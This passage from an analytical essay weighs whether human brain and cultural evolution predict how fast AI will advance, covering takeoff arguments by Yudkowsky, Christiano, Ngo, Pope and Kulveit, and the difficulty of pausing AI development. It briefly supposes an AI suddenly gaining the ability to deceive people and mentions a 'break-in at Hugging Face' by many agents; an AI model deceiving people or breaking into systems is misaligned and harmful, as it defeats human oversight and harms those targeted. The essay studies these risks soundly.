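But niche construction also has to change natural selection, and Baciak and colleagues don't measure that. Better notes may help every agent equally, so that no variety of agent spreads at the expense of another. In Stotz's terms, the notes belong to the developmental niche, since they affect what an agent can do. The comparison with beavers is so far only an analogy. Faster training code fits the construction loop without a comparison to biology.

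Selection would be possible if an AI found code it had written easier to work with than rival AIs did. Companies with a lot of such code would then have a reason to keep paying for the same AI, and the firm that made it would have more money to train its successors. Researchers could test this by giving several agents the same tasks in their own and each other's codebases. If each agent did best in its own, they could check whether that affected which AI companies bought. People would still do the selecting, as farmers do when they choose which animals to breed.

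Baciak and colleagues accept that AI is not yet improving itself in a closed loop, which they believe would mean changing its own design and goals, not just its surroundings. They think it is getting closer, but give no measure of how close it is.

### Stopping on purpose

The gain of the feedback loop in AI development depends partly on human decisions. People who run AI firms can measure how much AI contributes to research and pause training if the results worry them, and governments can order them to. Early humans couldn't notice that their brains were growing, let alone decide to stop it, so hunger or scarce prey could end a biological runaway but foresight couldn't.

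Local resistance stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled in three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. These cancellations weaken the feedback loops that run through computing and revenue, but firms could still improve their software using the computers they already have. If labour can easily replace computing, a pause would therefore have to cover the research itself.

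A pause is also hard to maintain. A firm that stops alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals, so each firm has a reason to wait for the others to stop. The computers, code and methods remain during a pause, and chip factories may keep working, so research could restart with more computing power than before. If progress were accelerating, each generation of AI would also leave less time than the last to notice a problem and agree to stop.

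## Does human evolution tell us how fast AI will advance?

How much time people would have to pause AI development depends on how suddenly AI improves. Some researchers expect a sudden leap because they think our own ancestors made one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same design.
2. Humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees do.
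3. A fairly small improvement in a mind can therefore bring a huge gain in what it can do.
4. AI developers may hit on such an improvement too, and AI would then leap ahead.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The third follows only if the difference in brains produced the difference in power, but humans also have larger populations, language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, which could also explain it. The fourth holds only if whatever caused the human leap has a counterpart in AI.

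### Returns to a better brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) gave a detailed version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He points out that the path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't require a brain a hundred times larger, so a step up in intelligence can't always need exponentially more hardware. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's "algorithms", meaning how it processes information. If size alone had been enough, selection could have enlarged the brain much sooner.

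Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. A mutation might let a brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking had little value, brains should then shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. But hominin brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Larger brains would also have made better algorithms more valuable, because each improvement would run on more neurons. He thinks this feedback may have played a significant role, but he doesn't estimate its gain.

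Yudkowsky also argues that improvements can't have become much less rewarding as brains evolved. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, an advantage of 3 per cent gives it a 6 per cent chance and takes about 875 generations. Reducing the advantage to 0.3 per cent lowers the chance to 0.6 per cent and lengthens the spread to about 8,750 generations, or nearly a quarter of a million years. Brain evolution should therefore have nearly stalled if each mutation had helped much less than the one before, but Yudkowsky thinks the fossils show steady or slightly accelerating growth. He doesn't conclude that improvements became easier to find, because selection for intelligence probably became stronger.

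The long standstill in brain size before 700,000 years ago fits this picture poorly. Yudkowsky himself also mentions an exception. If people prefer mates who seem the cleverest, a tiny difference in intelligence can make a large difference in how many children someone has. An arms race between coalitions could have the same effect. Brains could then keep growing even though each improvement did less and less to help people solve problems, which is what developers want AI to do.

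Yudkowsky's other evidence for steady returns is that humans have no close rivals. If intelligence had become harder and harder to improve, he argues, other species should have nearly caught up. But some did come close, such as Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours. They and the other hominins have since died out.

To get from brains to AI, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that improves itself. Let W be the total work that has gone into improving a mind, and suppose its intelligence I rises in proportion to W. Natural selection works from outside at a roughly steady rate, so intelligence rises in a straight line. If the mind does the work itself, then

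dW/dt = kI

and growth becomes exponential, or faster still if I rises faster than W. Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving AI would either get stuck or break through into very rapid growth.

How fast AI advances depends on k, the amount of improvement a mind of a given intelligence can make per year. If I equals W, a k of 0.01 gives a doubling time of 69 years, while a k of 1 gives about eight months. We can't learn the value of k from fossils, because no hominin ever redesigned its own brain.

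### Selection for something else

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to this kind of argument in a 2018 blog post. Richard Ngo quotes the post at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), where "takeoff" means the rise of AI to abilities far beyond ours. Christiano argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology mainly because natural selection hardly favoured technological ability in their ancestors, and that simple changes might have made them much better at it. He adds that selection acts mostly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. Once selection began to favour these abilities, they could improve quickly.

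AI developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage. They should pick up simple improvements as they become available, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

A smooth rise can still be very fast. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years means growing 19 per cent a year, about six times the usual rate. Brain size offers another comparison, since our brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees. Suppose AI models needed only the same increase in size. If developers increased training data in proportion, as they often do, training would take about nine times as much computing. If computing grew 3.7-fold a year, as OpenAI's spending on it did from 2022 to 2025, a ninefold increase would take about 20 months.

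Ngo doubts that steady selection guarantees steady progress. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten people on average before it is lost. At 95 per cent, it passes through about twenty. Gradual gains in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful all at once. Ngo gave a 45 per cent chance that lack of selection is the main reason other animals don't have advanced cultural skills, 40 per cent that such skills aren't useful enough without better general abilities, and 15 per cent that they are too complex to evolve. He stresses that these are very rough guesses.

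Developers can also overlook simple improvements for a long time. Ngo's example is neural networks, which AI researchers largely dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons* (1969). If a good idea arrives late, when much more computing power is available, it may cause a larger jump. Developers also don't always select for exactly what they want, because they may train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow.

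On the other hand, as Ngo notes, an animal has to do everything for itself, while people can make up for what an AI lacks. An AI with serious gaps can therefore still be worth paying for. This is a good reason to expect smooth growth in usefulness, and it fits Epoch AI's index, which has climbed steadily with only one clear change of pace. But Christiano's argument covers only the qualities developers aim for, and he says other features of a technology often change rapidly. An AI could become steadily better at programming and still suddenly acquire an ability to deceive people.

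### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) explains the human leap differently. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI's abilities that existing safety methods fail to keep up with. Pope argues that animals learn a great deal during their lives but lose almost all of it when they die, so only genes carry improvements forward. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation learned.

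To show how large this effect could be, he assumes that a brain makes two small changes per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If one in 10,000 enters the culture, that adds more than 100,000 cultural changes for each round of genetic selection. The comparison is crude because a change in one brain isn't equal to a generation of selection across a population. Much learning is also repetitive; every child learns to walk, for example. But the estimate leaves plenty of room for error, and it helps explain how technology could advance so far in the last 10,000 years without larger brains.

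Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers put most of their computing into a single large model, rather than training millions of small ones and throwing away what each has learned. They often train new models from scratch, but each new model uses far more computing than the last. If each generation uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier generations together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so reusing all of that work would save little.

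He accepts that AI could still improve very quickly by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap, and thinks researchers should study them directly.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that animals have always had ways to pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. If passing on more was so useful, it is strange that so few species did it. Perhaps the capacity already existed and something else, such as fire or symbolic language, made it more valuable. Culture may also have become its own evolutionary process, with ideas competing and spreading between minds.

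Kulveit illustrates this with a magic spell that is only 128 bits long and raises its user's fitness by half. An ape could easily pass on that much information, so the leap would depend on finding the spell by chance. We don't know whether the human leap was more like discovering a spell or gaining a better memory. Kulveit therefore thinks Pope can't rule out something similar in AI.

Pope answered that other animals already pass on roughly as much information as they can. Each generation gets the same head start, so knowledge doesn't build up. Kulveit doubted that animals are at this limit, since people have taught some apes to use signs, which suggests that ape brains can handle more than apes normally pass on.

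A small model helps to separate these claims. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed fraction of what the previous generation knew. In the last column, existing knowledge also leads to new discoveries equal to 2 per cent of the stock. The stock of knowledge eventually settles at these levels:

| Fraction passed on | Knowledge doesn't help discovery | Knowledge helps discovery |
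|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 12.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 33 |
| 99% | 100 | grows without limit |

Pope is right that passing on a lot of knowledge isn't enough. At 50 per cent, every generation inherits something, but the stock stays tiny. The bottom row, however, shows that a small improvement can turn a limited stock into a runaway one by raising the loop gain from 0.97 to 1.01. A leap can come from crossing such a threshold, so the lack of waste in AI training doesn't rule one out. Kulveit's caution seems justified on this point, although he doesn't show that AI is near a threshold.

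### Could AI systems build up their own culture?

If the genetic loop caused the human leap in intelligence, we should watch for better model designs and training methods. If culture caused it, we should watch what AI systems pass on to one another.

The evidence suggests that culture explains most of the gap in power. Technology multiplied after brains had stopped growing, and two-year-old children do about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems. But brains mattered too. Yudkowsky argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. If people needed both better brains and culture, we can't sensibly divide the credit between them, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

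AI has already received much of human culture because developers train it on what people have written. A new channel of inheritance would have to carry what AI systems learn for themselves. There are several ways this could happen:

- **Shared weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. A copy of the weights keeps all of it, whereas a physicist's child starts with no physics. But the copy knows nothing that the original didn't.
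- **Copied memory.** Systems can save notes and let other systems read them. Kulveit complained in 2023 that GPT-4 forgot what it had learned in one conversation when the next began, and saved notes partly solve this problem. They can also preserve mistakes.
- **Communicating agents.** Agents can tell each other what they have found while they work. The knowledge lasts only if someone saves it or trains a later model on it.

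All of these can pass on information, so calling them inheritance is reasonable. For a leap in intelligence like ours, that information would also have to accumulate. Coding agents can already do this on a small scale by leaving better code for later agents to build on. But the agents in the NanoGPT test soon ran out of easy improvements, which looks more like a stock settling at its limit than runaway growth. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that many agents can pursue the same course of action, but it isn't evidence that they can build up knowledge over many generations.

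A better test would keep the model's weights fixed and let each group of agents read the notes of the groups before it. If performance levelled off after a few rounds, the notes would be useful but would not cause runaway feedback. If performance kept rising at least as fast on tasks that didn't get easier, AI systems would have something much closer to cumulative culture.

In 2013, Yudkowsky raised the related possibility that humans have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge, since we rely on slow speech and years of schooling, while AI systems could copy entire skills. He also gave the counterargument that the first small amount of sharing may have brought most of the benefit. In the model above, later improvements in sharing matter more. Going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the stock tenfold, while going from 50 to 90 raises it fivefold. That result depends on new discoveries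 staying as easy as old ones, but research on AI software suggests they get harder.

### Learning from a single case

Our ancestors' hands, diets, social groups and ways of communicating all changed along with their brains. If several species had independently evolved and built computers, we could check which of these changes they shared. Humans are the only case we have, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can each choose the change that supports their own forecast.

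We are also a product of the evolution we are trying to judge. If intelligent life almost never evolves, most planets have nobody to notice, and those who do exist may mistake their luck for what normally happens. Yudkowsky illustrates this with lockpickers. Suppose many people each have one hour to open two locks in order, and the locks take 10 and 100 hours on average. Only about one person in 2,000 succeeds, and the successful ones spend an average of about 20 minutes on each lock. They couldn't tell from their own times that one lock was ten times harder than the other, or that both usually take far longer than an hour.

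Yudkowsky argues that this problem probably doesn't affect the last stretch of human evolution much. Very unlikely steps should be spread fairly evenly over billions of years, so one probably didn't fall within the few million years since *Australopithecus*. Such a step could still have come much earlier, perhaps between spider-like and lizard-like animals. If he is right, the change from ape-like to human minds may have been as easy for natural selection as it looks. But his argument doesn't show whether better brains or culture contributed more to that change.

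Human evolution is a single case, so it can disprove a universal rule, such as the claim that a large gain in power always requires a vastly larger brain, but it is a poor basis for predicting how fast AI will advance. The human leap was sudden only by evolutionary standards, since more than three million years passed between the first stone tools and the first computers. To forecast AI progress from it, we would have to know how many months of AI research correspond to a thousand generations of natural selection, and we can't learn that from our own history.
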